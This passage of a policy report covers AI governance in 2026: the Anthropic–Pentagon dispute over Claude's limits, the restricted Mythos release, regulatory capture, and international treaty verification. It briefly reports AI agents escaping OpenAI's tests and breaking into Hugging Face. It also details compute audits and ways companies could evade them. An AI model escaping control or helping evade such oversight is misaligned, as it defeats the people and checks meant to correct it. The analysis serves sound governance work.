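The department's terms for Claude allowed uses such as foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The limits were purely contractual, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic couldn't directly see how the department used Claude or enforce the limits technically.

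In autumn 2025 the department asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept these two, and offered to help the department move to another supplier. On 24 February 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, gave the company three days to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without the limits.

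Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology, and Hegseth announced that military contractors could no longer do any business with the company. Hegseth signed a formal designation on 3 March. The next day Emil Michael, the official whose memorandum justified the designation, emailed Anthropic's chief executive about a draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

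The department's main argument is that elected leaders must control the armed forces. Hegseth accused Anthropic of seeking a veto over military operations. According to Michael, the company's leaders said at a meeting that the department would have to call them in real time for an exception to one of the limits. He also objected that an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in an operation. Before the designation, Amodei told the department that the company did not object to that use.

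The government's lawyer, Sharon Swingle, told an appeals court that there was a "very real prospect of new red lines", according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). An army that has built its planning around a model can't easily replace it during a war. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank, supports the department's position. In the institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, Thayer (2026) similarly stresses the uncertainty that arises when an essential supplier keeps control over lawful military uses.

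Anthropic argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could have grave consequences. It also argued that AI enables surveillance that "existing law was not written to address". In court, it said the government had punished it for its public views and denied it a fair hearing.

Anthropic brought two cases because the department had relied on two procurement laws. In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled for the company on most of its claims on 27 August. She found that the government had illegally retaliated against Anthropic for its speech and had denied it a proper hearing. She also found that the older law, from 2010, concerns adversaries who might sabotage a system, and that Anthropic didn't fit that description. By then, the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Lin wrote that the department was free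 to choose another supplier but not to impose these broader penalties.

In April, the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, had already refused to suspend the other designation while it considered the case. The judges weighed a limited financial risk to one company against interfering with military purchases during a conflict, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On 25 September they ruled two to one for the department.

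This second designation rests on a broader 2018 law that covers the risk that "any person" might "manipulate" a product to deny its function. The majority held that this requires no bad motive and "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it" (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label*, 2026). Anthropic can't alter a model once the department has installed it, but it shapes each new version through training. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department "reasonably feared" a change that would stop Claude from performing national security functions (Huamani, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, 2026).

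Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She read the 2018 law as aimed at deception and subversion, not at a contractor that openly insists on its terms. She warned that any company that replaced Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same designation.

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse predicted that it would probably agree to rehear it (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026). Unless a court overturns the second designation, the department can keep Claude out of its own systems and out of the work contractors do for it.

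The dispute shows a weakness in relying on contracts, because a government that can't rewrite a supplier's terms can still drop the supplier and penalise it. Hegseth told Anthropic that the department had many other suppliers that had never raised such concerns. By June the department was testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI as replacements, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026). Having several suppliers protects an army against one company's secret loyalty, but it also lets a government choose the company that asks for the fewest limits. A law that put the same limits in every contract would remove that option.

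The department has reason to worry about hidden behaviour in a model it didn't train, but this applies to every supplier, so it is a better reason to audit them all than to exclude one. The department can also plan more easily around limits that a company states openly than around limits it conceals.

Neither Anthropic nor the defence department is well placed to set the limits permanently. Voters can't remove Anthropic's executives, who could drop the restrictions next year. A defence secretary who decides what counts as lawful is judging his own conduct. Both sides' arguments support having Congress set the limits. If it banned mass surveillance with AI and set conditions for autonomous weapons, a contract for "all lawful uses" would include those limits, and courts would interpret them. Congress would also have to give an independent inspector access to records of how the department uses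 its models, because Anthropic couldn't see whether the department had kept to the agreed limits.

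## Avoiding rules against misuse that concentrate power further

Even if Congress limited what the government may do with AI, very few people could still end up controlling the strongest models, because many rules against misuse reduce the number of people who have a capability. Suppose that each organisation with access to a dangerous model has a 1% chance per year of a thief or rogue employee misusing it. With 500 organisations, the chance of at least one case of misuse within a year is 99% (1 − 0.99^500). With 50, it falls to 39%. But those 50 gain an advantage over the other 450, which lose a tool they could have used to defend themselves.

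### Who received Mythos

Anthropic faced this choice with Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model unusually good at hacking. It had already found thousands of serious software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. On 7 April 2026, the company announced the model but kept it from the public to give software makers time to repair their products first. Willison, an independent developer, agreed with the decision in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* (2026).

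Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* lists the launch partners that received the model. They are the three largest cloud companies (Amazon, Microsoft and Google), Apple, the chip designers Nvidia and Broadcom, the network equipment maker Cisco, the security companies CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, the bank JPMorganChase, and the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software got access, according to WaveSpeedAI's *What Is Claude Mythos Preview*.

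All the launch partners are headquartered in the United States, and several already dominate the markets for chips, cloud computing or search. Amazon and Google also own stakes in Anthropic. There was still a good reason to choose them: their software runs almost everywhere. When Microsoft repairs a flaw in Windows, every hospital that installs the update is safer, even without access to Mythos. But a hospital that runs its own patient-records program couldn't use the model to check it.

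In June Anthropic released its next model in two versions. Everyone could use Fable 5, which had safeguards against hacking and sensitive biology. Anthropic worked with the US government to deploy Mythos 5, which had some safeguards lifted, to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). Offering two versions reduces the conflict between preventing misuse and avoiding concentrated power, since the public loses only the dangerous abilities.

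The government soon had a say over the list too. After export controls took both models off the market that month, Anthropic needed clearance to restore Mythos 5 and at first got it only for certain US organisations (Euronews' *Anthropic cleared to restore Mythos 5 to certain US organisations* (2026)).

### How the EU got access

European officials wanted to know what Mythos could do to European networks. In early May, Anthropic declined an invitation to discuss the model with members of the European Parliament and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, reportedly because the invitation came at short notice. LaCasse reports in *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model* that the AI Office had also held talks with the company without getting access. Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said the Commission would make sure it got access, if needed, once its powers began in August.

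OpenAI saw an opportunity and offered the Commission access to a new model that could find and exploit weaknesses in software. George Osborne, a former British finance minister who led the discussions for the company, made the offer in writing. He said OpenAI was also contacting member states to help them protect their institutions, utilities and infrastructure.

In this case, competition between developers led to an offer of access before the law could compel one. But the Commission supervises OpenAI, and a regulator that depends on a company's goodwill for access may hesitate to fine it.

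The Commission confirmed on 10 September that ENISA had access to Mythos 5 (The News International's *EU cybersecurity agency granted access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 model for testing* (2026)). Negotiations had taken five months, and ENISA was by then also testing OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, according to BDM's *Après cinq mois de négociations, l’UE accède enfin à Claude Mythos 5* (2026). Access came less than six weeks after the Commission's powers began, which suggests the powers helped, although Anthropic may have been about to agree anyway.

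The delay used up most of the head start that a restricted release is supposed to give defenders. In early November Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which later performed about as well as Mythos 5 in British hacking tests. ENISA therefore had Mythos 5 for about eight weeks before anyone could download a similar model. American partners that received Mythos 5 at launch had almost five months, apart from the interruption in June.

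Hans de Vries, a former member of ENISA's management board, doubted that the lack of access was a disaster, because companies were successfully repairing their software with weaker models. If he is right, a defender left off the list works somewhat more slowly and less thoroughly. The disadvantage would be greater if no other model came close to the restricted model's abilities.

### Fixed costs and small developers

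Rules can also concentrate power by making it too expensive for small companies to compete. Many compliance costs hardly depend on a company's size. A safety framework takes roughly as long to write for a thousand customers as for a million, and an outside evaluator has to run the same tests in either case.

Suppose a full compliance programme costs $5 million a year, enough for ten specialists and an outside evaluation, while a duty to file short reports costs $50,000. The table compares these costs for two developers.

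| | Developer with revenue of $50 billion | Developer with revenue of $25 million |
|---|---|---|
| Full programme, $5 million | 0.01% of revenue | 20% of revenue |
| Short reports, $50,000 | 0.0001% of revenue | 0.2% of revenue |

The small developer would have to raise its prices by about a fifth and keep all its customers to recover the cost of the full programme. Its larger rival could easily absorb the same cost. Compliance work therefore burdens small developers more, even when fines are based on turnover.

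However, comparing the programme's cost with revenue can exaggerate the burden on a well-funded start-up. If the small developer spends $300 million of its investors' money on training, the full programme adds less than 2% to its spending. The burden is much heavier for a company that trains cheaply. Winter and Bullock (2026) note in *Radical Optionality* that DeepSeek apparently spent less than $6 million on the final training run for the base model behind its R1, so a $5 million programme would have nearly doubled that cost.

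What a rule requires therefore matters as much as how many companies it covers. Winter and Bullock describe a reporting rule proposed under President Biden that would have required about five companies to email the government once every few months. A rule like that would hardly keep anyone out of the market.

### Rules that only some companies have read

Small developers can't budget for rules they haven't seen. The US government has not published its voluntary framework for testing models before release, although the large companies that attended the White House briefing in August know what it contains. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the public and much of the industry didn't know which models the framework covered, what its thresholds were or which "trusted partners" would get early access to the strongest models.

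The framework reportedly covers only closed models, not those with open weights. This could help smaller companies by sparing them a review. But some open-weight developers fear that customers will prefer closed models that look "government-approved", and they don't know whether they could submit their own models for the same approval. They also worry that a few dominant companies are shaping the rules in private.

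These complaints are plausible, but nobody has shown that the large companies wrote the terms to exclude competitors. Secrecy can exclude them even if nobody intended it to. If a hospital's insurer asks whether the government has reviewed a model, a developer that knows how to qualify can say yes, while its smaller rival can't find out whom to ask. The scheme gives closed developers this advantage while omitting the Chinese open models that worry Washington most.

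People who usually disagree about regulation criticized the arrangement. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, called it a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime". Americans for Responsible Innovation, which wants stricter rules, argued that a rulebook for protecting the public doesn't work if only technology companies know what is in it.

### Civilian or security-service oversight

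Under the June executive order, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence agency, decides which models count as covered frontier models. The tests used may be classified. Representative Lori Trahan argues that this work "belongs in a civilian agency, where it can be seen and questioned", and her FRONTIER Act would give it to a civilian body.

Her argument is partly about accountability. A company, a journalist or a court can challenge a decision more easily if the agency publishes its reasons, and intelligence agencies seldom do. There is also a conflict of interest. The NSA helps protect American networks, but it also collects intelligence by breaking into foreign ones. If a new model finds a flaw in software that a foreign government uses, the agency may want to exploit it before anyone repairs it, which would leave hospitals that use the same software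 exposed.

The regulator may also gain privileged access to the models it examines. Nolan reports that the government would hold models in high-security environments during the 30-day review and limit access by the developer's employees. Those limits could prevent risky internal use, but during the review officials might have better access to the world's strongest model than its developer does.

Political disputes make that power more dangerous. Transformer's *The campaign to stop federal AI laws is backfiring* reports that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth pushed for stricter controls on models such as Mythos. Hegseth may have been right about the risk, but his department was in a legal fight with Anthropic. If he also controlled approvals, Anthropic couldn't tell whether a refusal was based on a test result or the lawsuit.

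The case for the security services rests mostly on their competence. Winter and Bullock point out that no private company has comparable experience in protecting secrets from foreign spies, though they don't propose putting the security services in charge. The government already has a classification system, security clearances and intelligence on what foreign states are trying to steal. A new civilian agency would have to borrow or build all of that, and its staff would have less experience of real attacks on networks. If its test results leaked, attackers could learn exactly which abilities to look for.

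A civilian agency could make the decisions while the NSA ran classified tests and advised it. The agency would publish its criteria and a short statement of reasons, and legislators with security clearances would see the rest. This would be slower than leaving everything to the NSA, and the civilian officials would need enough expertise to disagree with its advice.

### Is Anthropic trying to capture its regulator?

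Regulatory capture happens when an industry bends rules to serve its own interests instead of the public's. In October 2025, David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch (2025), in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). He also blamed the company for a "state regulatory frenzy" that he said was hurting start-ups. A year later, he made a similar charge against the draft federal bill with a 10^25 FLOP threshold.

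Anthropic responds that its proposal exempts start-ups. The *Advanced AI Framework*, which Anthropic (2026) published in June, covers only developers that train models above 10^25 FLOP and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. "It's hard to imagine a startup meeting that threshold," Cesar Fernandez, who leads the company's relations with US states and local governments, told WIRED. WIRED was less sure, because competing at the frontier now takes billions of dollars and a handful of promising start-ups could arguably meet the threshold.

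But the leaked bill doesn't match the framework. *Draft bill tied to Anthropic would let courts halt AI models* (Rijo, 2026) reports that anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model above 10^25 operations would count as a frontier developer. The draft also has a $500 million revenue test, but a start-up doesn't have to meet it to fall under this basic definition. The draft never names Anthropic, but Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, confirmed that the company had turned the framework's ideas into legislative language for a few congressional offices. Sacks's objection is therefore a reasonable criticism of the draft, but a much weaker one of the framework.

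Safety advocates suspected a different kind of capture, in which a company writes rules too weak to restrain it. Under the draft, outside evaluators could certify themselves, according to Hashim. To block a model, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court, which could suspend the model for an initial 45 days. The court would have to weigh how blocking the model would harm its developer and users. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objected that the draft didn't tell the court to weigh the harm of leaving the model available.

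Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, quotes Cimino's reply. Cimino argued that the power to halt a model is substantial and that courts should guard against its abuse, but accepted that the standard "can't be so high that the power never gets used". He also promised to revise the parts that would override state laws. Mowshowitz takes the risk of abuse seriously but thinks the draft put Anthropic's business interests first.

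Anthropic's motives are hard to judge from outside, and a sincere company can still propose a rule that benefits it. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) is willing to accept that Dario Amodei's concern is genuine, but notes that Anthropic is winning the race it wants to slow down. He thinks the industry shouldn't regulate itself, however sincere its leaders are.

The text of a proposal is better evidence than its author's motives. A company that wanted to hold back competitors would propose duties that were expensive for small developers but cost it little. Anthropic's record is mixed. When it endorsed SB 53, Anthropic said the law would formalise practices it already followed, so compliance would cost it less than it would cost a newcomer. But in 2025 Anthropic's *The need for transparency in Frontier AI* suggested a revenue cut-off of around $100 million, and the company has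 since raised its proposed cut-off to $500 million, which exempts more small rivals. Fines under the framework would also grow with a company's global revenue.

A company's reaction to amendments is also evidence of its motives. Congress could add the framework's size test to the draft's basic definition and give the regulator an easier way to block a model in an emergency. A company seeking only safety would have little reason to oppose the first change and some reason to support the second. If Anthropic lobbied against either, the charge of capture would be much stronger.

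*Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Sacks would rather rely on product liability than on an approval regime. The EU's strict product liability rules apply from 9 December 2026. Liability needs no compute threshold and doesn't let officials choose who may use a model. But it pays victims only after the harm, and no developer could compensate the victims of a pandemic. After a cyberattack, a hospital might also struggle to prove that a defect in the model, rather than the criminal's skill, caused its losses.

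### Reducing the conflict, and what it costs

Duties scaled to size protect small developers, but they can miss dangerous models and discourage companies near a threshold from growing. With the $5 million programme above, a company that grew from $499 million to $501 million in revenue would gain $2 million in sales and pay $5 million for compliance. It might put off growing or move some revenue into an affiliate. Phasing in duties between, say, $100 million and $1 billion in revenue would make the jump in compliance costs smaller but the law more complicated. A small developer with a dangerous model should still have to test it, perhaps with a government laboratory doing the work for free. Taxpayers would then pay for testing that could otherwise drive the developer out of the market.

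Published criteria let every company see what it must do, and let an organisation that doesn't get access ask why. They would be especially useful for the list of trusted partners, since a place on it is worth a lot of money. But publishing them also lets a developer design a model to stay just outside the definition, and shows foreign governments which abilities worry the United States.

**Appeal to the courts** makes it harder for officials to favour or punish a company. Anthropic's framework suggests that the regulator act only on listed violations, treat equally capable models alike and have its decisions reviewed quickly in court. But hearings take time, and Mowshowitz argues that with frontier AI, the government should take a model down first and argue afterwards. The framework allows this in emergencies, through temporary orders that lapse unless a court upholds them.

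A mistaken order to block a model for ten days would cost Anthropic about $370 million if the model brought in a fifth of its sales, based on third-quarter revenue of about $185 million a day. That is a reason to require a hearing within days, but not to keep online until then a model that may help build a biological weapon.

**Access for vetted defenders and researchers** spreads a capability without giving it to everyone. Someone has to choose who gets access, though, and each extra organisation adds some risk of misuse. An independent body could reserve places for hospitals, foreign partners such as ENISA, and researchers who test models for secret loyalties. Applicants with few security staff could send their software to a shared testing centre instead of getting direct access. The centre would be cheaper to protect than hundreds of separate accounts, but applicants would have to trust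 it with their code.

**Expiry dates** stop an emergency restriction from becoming permanent. They suit limits on access to hacking abilities. Once anyone can download an equally capable model, such a limit prevents little misuse but still favours the approved organisations. A limit could end after six months unless the regulator showed that it still kept the ability from attackers. But a useful rule may lapse through neglect, especially if only the legislature can renew it. Winter and Bullock note that Congress passed just 27 bills that became law in 2023.

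### Radical optionality

Winter and Bullock would delay most heavy legal obligations and first build governments' capacity to regulate well if needed, an approach they call "radical optionality". They argue that nobody knows what future AI systems will be able to do, and that it takes years to recruit experts and set up secure ways to test models. A government that waits for an obvious danger before preparing may respond with harsh and ineffective rules.

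In the meantime, they would require companies to report and publish information about their models, then add audits. They would also protect whistleblowers, develop security standards and let an agency update the legal definition of a frontier model. Above all, they would pay whatever it takes to hire good people. They estimate that Britain's AI Security Institute gets roughly ten times as much money as CAISI, and consider even that far too little.

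This approach eases several of the conflicts above. Taxpayers pay for most of it, so small developers don't face large fixed costs. Officials who understand the technology are less likely to depend on companies for access, advice or draft laws. In June, while Congress was looking for a federal approach, OpenAI published a full framework, according to the Institute for Security and Technology. A legislature with its own experts could treat such documents as an interested party's first proposal.

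A capable government can also abuse its capacity. Winter and Bullock leave wider emergency powers out of their plan for this reason, citing the defence department's treatment of Anthropic as a warning. They prefer measures that help a government understand models without helping it control people. Like Forethought, they want government AI to refuse illegal orders. But a ministry that knows about every company's weaknesses could use that knowledge to threaten them. Parliaments and courts would need to oversee the new capacity from the start.

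Harm may also occur while the government prepares. Winter and Bullock acknowledge that releasing a model like Mythos to the public without warning would probably have been legal in the United States in April 2026. A well-staffed agency might have recognised the danger, but without the power to block the release it could only have asked Anthropic to wait. Reporting duties and hiring can come first for most risks. But for the few abilities that could cause irreversible harm, a narrow emergency power has to exist before the agency is fully ready, with a court reviewing each use of that power within days.

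## Agreeing rules across borders

A country's emergency powers over its own developers don't cover a model released abroad. Governments can respond together by sharing research, testing models the same way, reporting to one another or accepting binding principles. They could also limit what developers may build and let outsiders check that everyone complies, but no treaty does this for frontier AI yet.

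### What international bodies can do now

The UN General Assembly created an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025 and appointed its 40 members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States voting against. The panel writes a yearly summary of the evidence but doesn't recommend policies or cover military AI. The Assembly also created a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, where governments can discuss the findings, and scheduled the first two meetings for Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027. The panel can't demand a company's test results, so it will learn little about unreleased models. But if negotiators accept the same evidence, they will have less to disagree about.

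National AI safety institutes formed a network in November 2024. Its ten founding members include Britain, the United States, the EU, Japan and Kenya, but not China. Since December 2025 it has been called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Members test the same models and compare results. A shared limit on models' hacking ability would mean little if the British and American institutes measured it differently. IFP, a Washington think tank, wants the institutes to also develop ways to verify international agreements. It notes that in July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to prepare to coordinate with other countries to control the pace of automated AI research.

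The G7, a group of seven large democracies, agreed a voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced AI in 2023. Since February 2025 the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, has published companies' own reports on how they follow it. Readers can compare the reports, but the OECD doesn't check them, and a company that stops reporting risks only its reputation.

The Council of Europe's convention on AI goes further because it is a treaty. The Council, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the EU, opened the convention for signature in September 2024. The EU, Britain, the United States, Canada and Japan have signed. Signatories must ratify the convention to be bound by it, and it enters into force after five ratifications, including at least three by Council members. By the end of 2025 it did not have enough ratifications to enter into force.

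The convention covers power concentration more directly than the EU's AI Act. Its parties must act to prevent the use of AI to undermine democratic institutions, including the separation of powers and the independence of judges. But it excludes national defence, and parties don't have to apply it to activities that protect their national security. Those activities must still respect international law and democratic processes. The convention covers public authorities and companies working for them. For other private companies, each state can either apply the convention's rules or take "other appropriate measures". A country could therefore ratify it without placing any new duty on a frontier developer.

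| Form of cooperation | Example | Can it compel a state? | Can it compel a company? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared science | UN panel and Global Dialogue | No | No |
| Shared testing methods | Network of national institutes | No | No |
| Public reporting | G7 code and OECD framework | No | No |
| Binding principles | Council of Europe convention | Legally, once in force for that state, but no court can fine it | Only through national law |
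| Verified limits | None yet | Yes, if the state joins | Through the state where it operates |

China and the United States, the two countries with the most frontier developers, also disagree about where to negotiate. China wants the UN to be the main channel for governing AI, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026), while the United States opposed even the UN's scientific panel. So far they have made more progress in direct talks with each other.

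### The US–China incident channel

Just after meeting Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 20 September 2026 that the United States had proposed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security (Sedensky, 2026, *Bessent*). The talks did not cover chip export controls, according to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026).

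After President Xi Jinping's visit to Washington, both governments said they would set up a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents and hold a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both statements, which are almost identical except that the American one calls AI "super intelligence". The two countries also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

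The announcements didn't define an incident. *U.S. to propose emergency AI notification system with China* (Brown, 2026) reports Bessent as saying that the talks had covered AI agents that nobody controls, and terrorists or other non-state groups using AI for cyber or biological attacks. In November he added that either government should be able to alert the other quickly to a serious incident involving its own models. But EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November* (2026) found no public information on who would staff the channel, which incidents would count or what a government should do after an alert.

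Such a channel would be most useful for preventing mistaken retaliation. Suppose the agents that escaped from OpenAI's tests had broken into a Chinese hospital instead of Hugging Face. China might have taken this for an American attack, and the United States could have used the channel to explain quickly that nobody had ordered it. The explanation would be more convincing if the two sides had already agreed what evidence to send with it, such as the agents' logs.

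A government can pass on only what it knows, though. OpenAI took nine days to understand what its agents had done, and until then Washington could not have told Beijing anything useful. Neither government has announced a penalty for staying silent, so the channel can't force governments, let alone companies, to share what they know.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said they had agreed that neither country should launch a major military operation without human involvement, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), reports Xi's call to keep AI under human control but doesn't mention military decisions. Even a clear promise would be very hard to check, because an outsider can't see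 whether an officer considered an attack or just approved what a machine proposed.

Amodei welcomed the incident channel and wants the United States to coordinate with China on safety while keeping its export controls. Doing both is possible but awkward, because China may suspect that a proposal to limit training is another way to hold it back. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department moved to further restrict China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

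### What a treaty would have to verify

Countries that distrust each other won't limit their own developers unless they can check that others are doing the same. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) lists what such checks could cover, including the properties of a training run, safety test results, how people use a finished model and how much computing power it takes.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would restrict large training runs. Members would set limits in FLOP, track AI chips and check how they are used. They would also ban research that advances towards superintelligence or makes the agreement harder to verify, since better algorithms could make the FLOP limits useless.

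Inspectors would start with the chips because these are physical objects that only a few companies can make. They could compare factory and sales records with the chips they find in data centres. *Summary: Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes two approaches from a 2024 paper by Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart. In the simpler one, international inspectors visit data centres, count the chips, look for signs of tampering and install cameras. The visits would resemble those under the START treaties on nuclear weapons.

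In the other approach, chips confirm their location by answering messages from servers at known places. A signal in optical fibre covers about 200 km per millisecond and has to travel both ways, so a chip that answers within 10 milliseconds can be at most 1,000 km away. Someone could delay the answer to make the chip seem farther away but couldn't make it seem closer. The method works only if nobody has copied the secret key that identifies the chip.

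Knowing where chips are isn't enough to tell whether they are training a banned model or answering customers' questions. *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are*, published by AI Frontiers, proposes putting American and Chinese inspectors inside the laboratories. They could read internal messages, work logs and code, and investigate the jobs that use the most computing power. Based on the earlier calculation, keeping one inspector from each country on duty around the clock at ten companies would take about 100 people, which would cost little compared with a training run.

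The greater drawback of inspections is that they can expose company secrets. An inspector who reads a company's code can remember it, and the inspector's government might want the secrets for its own developers. Other researchers therefore want machines to do the sensitive checks. *If you can't trust, then verify* describes a scheme in which one computer records a digital fingerprint of every file that leaves a data centre. A second computer, in a sealed environment, repeats a small sample of the calculations and checks whether the results match the fingerprints. It can also examine the sample for banned uses, but it reveals only whether the sample passed.

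These tools need more work before rival states could rely on them. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (2026) focuses on equipment that could be added quickly to existing data centres, because waiting for a new generation of chips would leave millions of old ones unchecked. If governments wanted a slowdown before the equipment was ready, they could start with human inspectors and accept some leaks.

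### Auditing what the chips do

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) describes the most detailed method for auditing how a company uses its chips. A company that wanted to slow down could keep all its chips but move many of them from developing better models to serving customers. The audit is meant to show whether it has done so.

First, the company logs everything that runs on its chips, measured in GPU-hours (one chip running for an hour). Each entry records the chip type and the time. Entries for research jobs also record the owner, the code and the data, and entries for work done by a model record which model ran and who used it. The log also links jobs to the people or AI agents that started them, so an auditor can trace a large job to its origin.

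Next, the company converts the different chips into a common unit and sorts the work into categories. "Capabilities" work includes experimenting with algorithms, preparing training data, training stronger models and using a model to help with any of these. Work that improves both safety and capabilities counts as capabilities work. AI does part of the sorting and people do the rest. The company also estimates how much of its computing power is idle.

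The company then publishes the totals, perhaps every two weeks, along with its methods and likely errors. It also describes about 30 randomly chosen projects that it classed as non-capabilities work. A third-party auditor checks the result. In one example, a company that isn't slowing down uses 66% of its computing power for capabilities, including 2% that serves customers but produces training data. After the slowdown, capabilities work uses 20% and serving customers uses 51%.

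Dean and Larsen think this basic version would fail under a real slowdown, because companies would then have strong reasons to cheat. A company could rent chips that don't appear in its logs, or label a capabilities experiment as safety research. They estimate that additional auditing measures could keep the error to about 6% even if companies tried hard to deceive the auditors.

If that means 6% of all the company's computing power, a company reporting 20% for capabilities might be using 26%. That would break the agreement, but 26% is about two-fifths of the original 66%, so most of the slowdown would still happen. However, the estimate is a forecast for a system nobody has run, and a state that helped its companies cheat would be harder to catch than a company acting alone.

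Auditors could use the random sample to find mislabelled work. The company would select projects at random, with probability proportional to the computing power they use. If 10% of the computing power labelled as non-capabilities work really went to capabilities, a sample of 30 would include at least one such project 96% of the time (1 − 0.9^30). If 2% did, the chance would be 45%, though fortnightly samples would soon raise it. The auditor would still have to recognise a mislabelled project from its description. For a treaty, someone other than the company should draw the sample.

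A 6% error matters more at a very large company. At OpenAI, 6% of the computing power it had at the end of 2025 would equal about 105,000 H100 chips. Those chips could complete a training run of 10^26 FLOP in about 28 days at the speed assumed earlier (40% of 10^15 operations a second per chip). The audit could confirm that a company had slowed its research overall and still miss one large model.

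### Why efficient training makes cheating easier

Anthropic disclosed that most of its 2026 models took fewer than 10^26 operations, which is bad news for this kind of verification because the chips for smaller training runs are easier to hide. The table uses the same assumptions about chip speed and allows 1.5 kilowatts per chip for power and cooling.

| Training compute | Chips needed to finish in 100 days | Electricity |
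|---|---|---|
| 10^26 FLOP | 29,000 | 43 megawatts |
| 10^25 FLOP | 2,900 | 4.3 megawatts |
| 10^24 FLOP | 290 | 0.4 megawatts |

A secret 43-megawatt data centre would be hard to hide from anyone studying power grids and satellite images. A 4-megawatt one wouldn't stand out, because a large hospital can use about that much power. At the earlier rate of algorithmic progress, a project that needs 43 megawatts today could manage with 4 in about 15 months.

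A thread started by backslashN discussed Plan A, a proposal for an international slowdown that would make improvements in algorithms public. Publishing them is reasonably safe while inspectors can watch every cluster large enough to use them. If small clusters are enough, publication also helps secret projects. One commenter concluded that a pause couldn't last as long as assumed in Plan A.

Vladimir Nesov said the time left to agree a treaty depends on how much compute the dangerous abilities require. He guessed that matching Anthropic's Fable 5 would still take about 10^26 FLOP, even with the latest techniques. If he is right, governments still have some time to agree a treaty on the strongest models, but much less to agree one that prevents misuse requiring less compute.

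Negotiators could lower the FLOP limit as algorithms improve, but inspectors would then have to visit many more data centres, including those of universities and ordinary businesses. Negotiators could also restrict research into better algorithms, but compliance would be much harder to verify, since researchers can develop an idea on a whiteboard and test it on a few chips.

### Nuclear inspections compared with AI

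Nuclear arms control is the usual model for an AI treaty because hostile states have accepted inspections under it. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries without nuclear weapons aren't diverting material from civilian programmes to weapons.

| | Nuclear weapons | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| What inspectors count | Uranium and plutonium | AI chips |
| Amount that matters | 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, under IAEA rules | A compute limit that has to fall as algorithms improve |
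| Civilian use | Most power reactors don't use weapons-grade uranium | The same chips train dangerous models and serve customers |
| Physical traces | Radiation, and shock waves from tests | Heat and power use, as at any data centre |
| Copying | Every bomb needs more material | Anyone with a copy of the weights can make another |
| Who does the work | Mostly governments | Mostly private companies |
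| Records | Material accounts, samples and seals | Detailed logs of computing jobs, which a company could falsify |

AI inspectors would have some advantages over nuclear inspectors. TSMC makes most of the advanced chips, and computers, unlike uranium, can record their own activity. But nuclear inspectors can treat weapons-grade material as suspicious wherever they find it, while a chip looks the same whatever it computes. The biggest difference is that model weights, unlike bombs, can be copied, so shutting down a data centre does nothing about copies that someone has already made.

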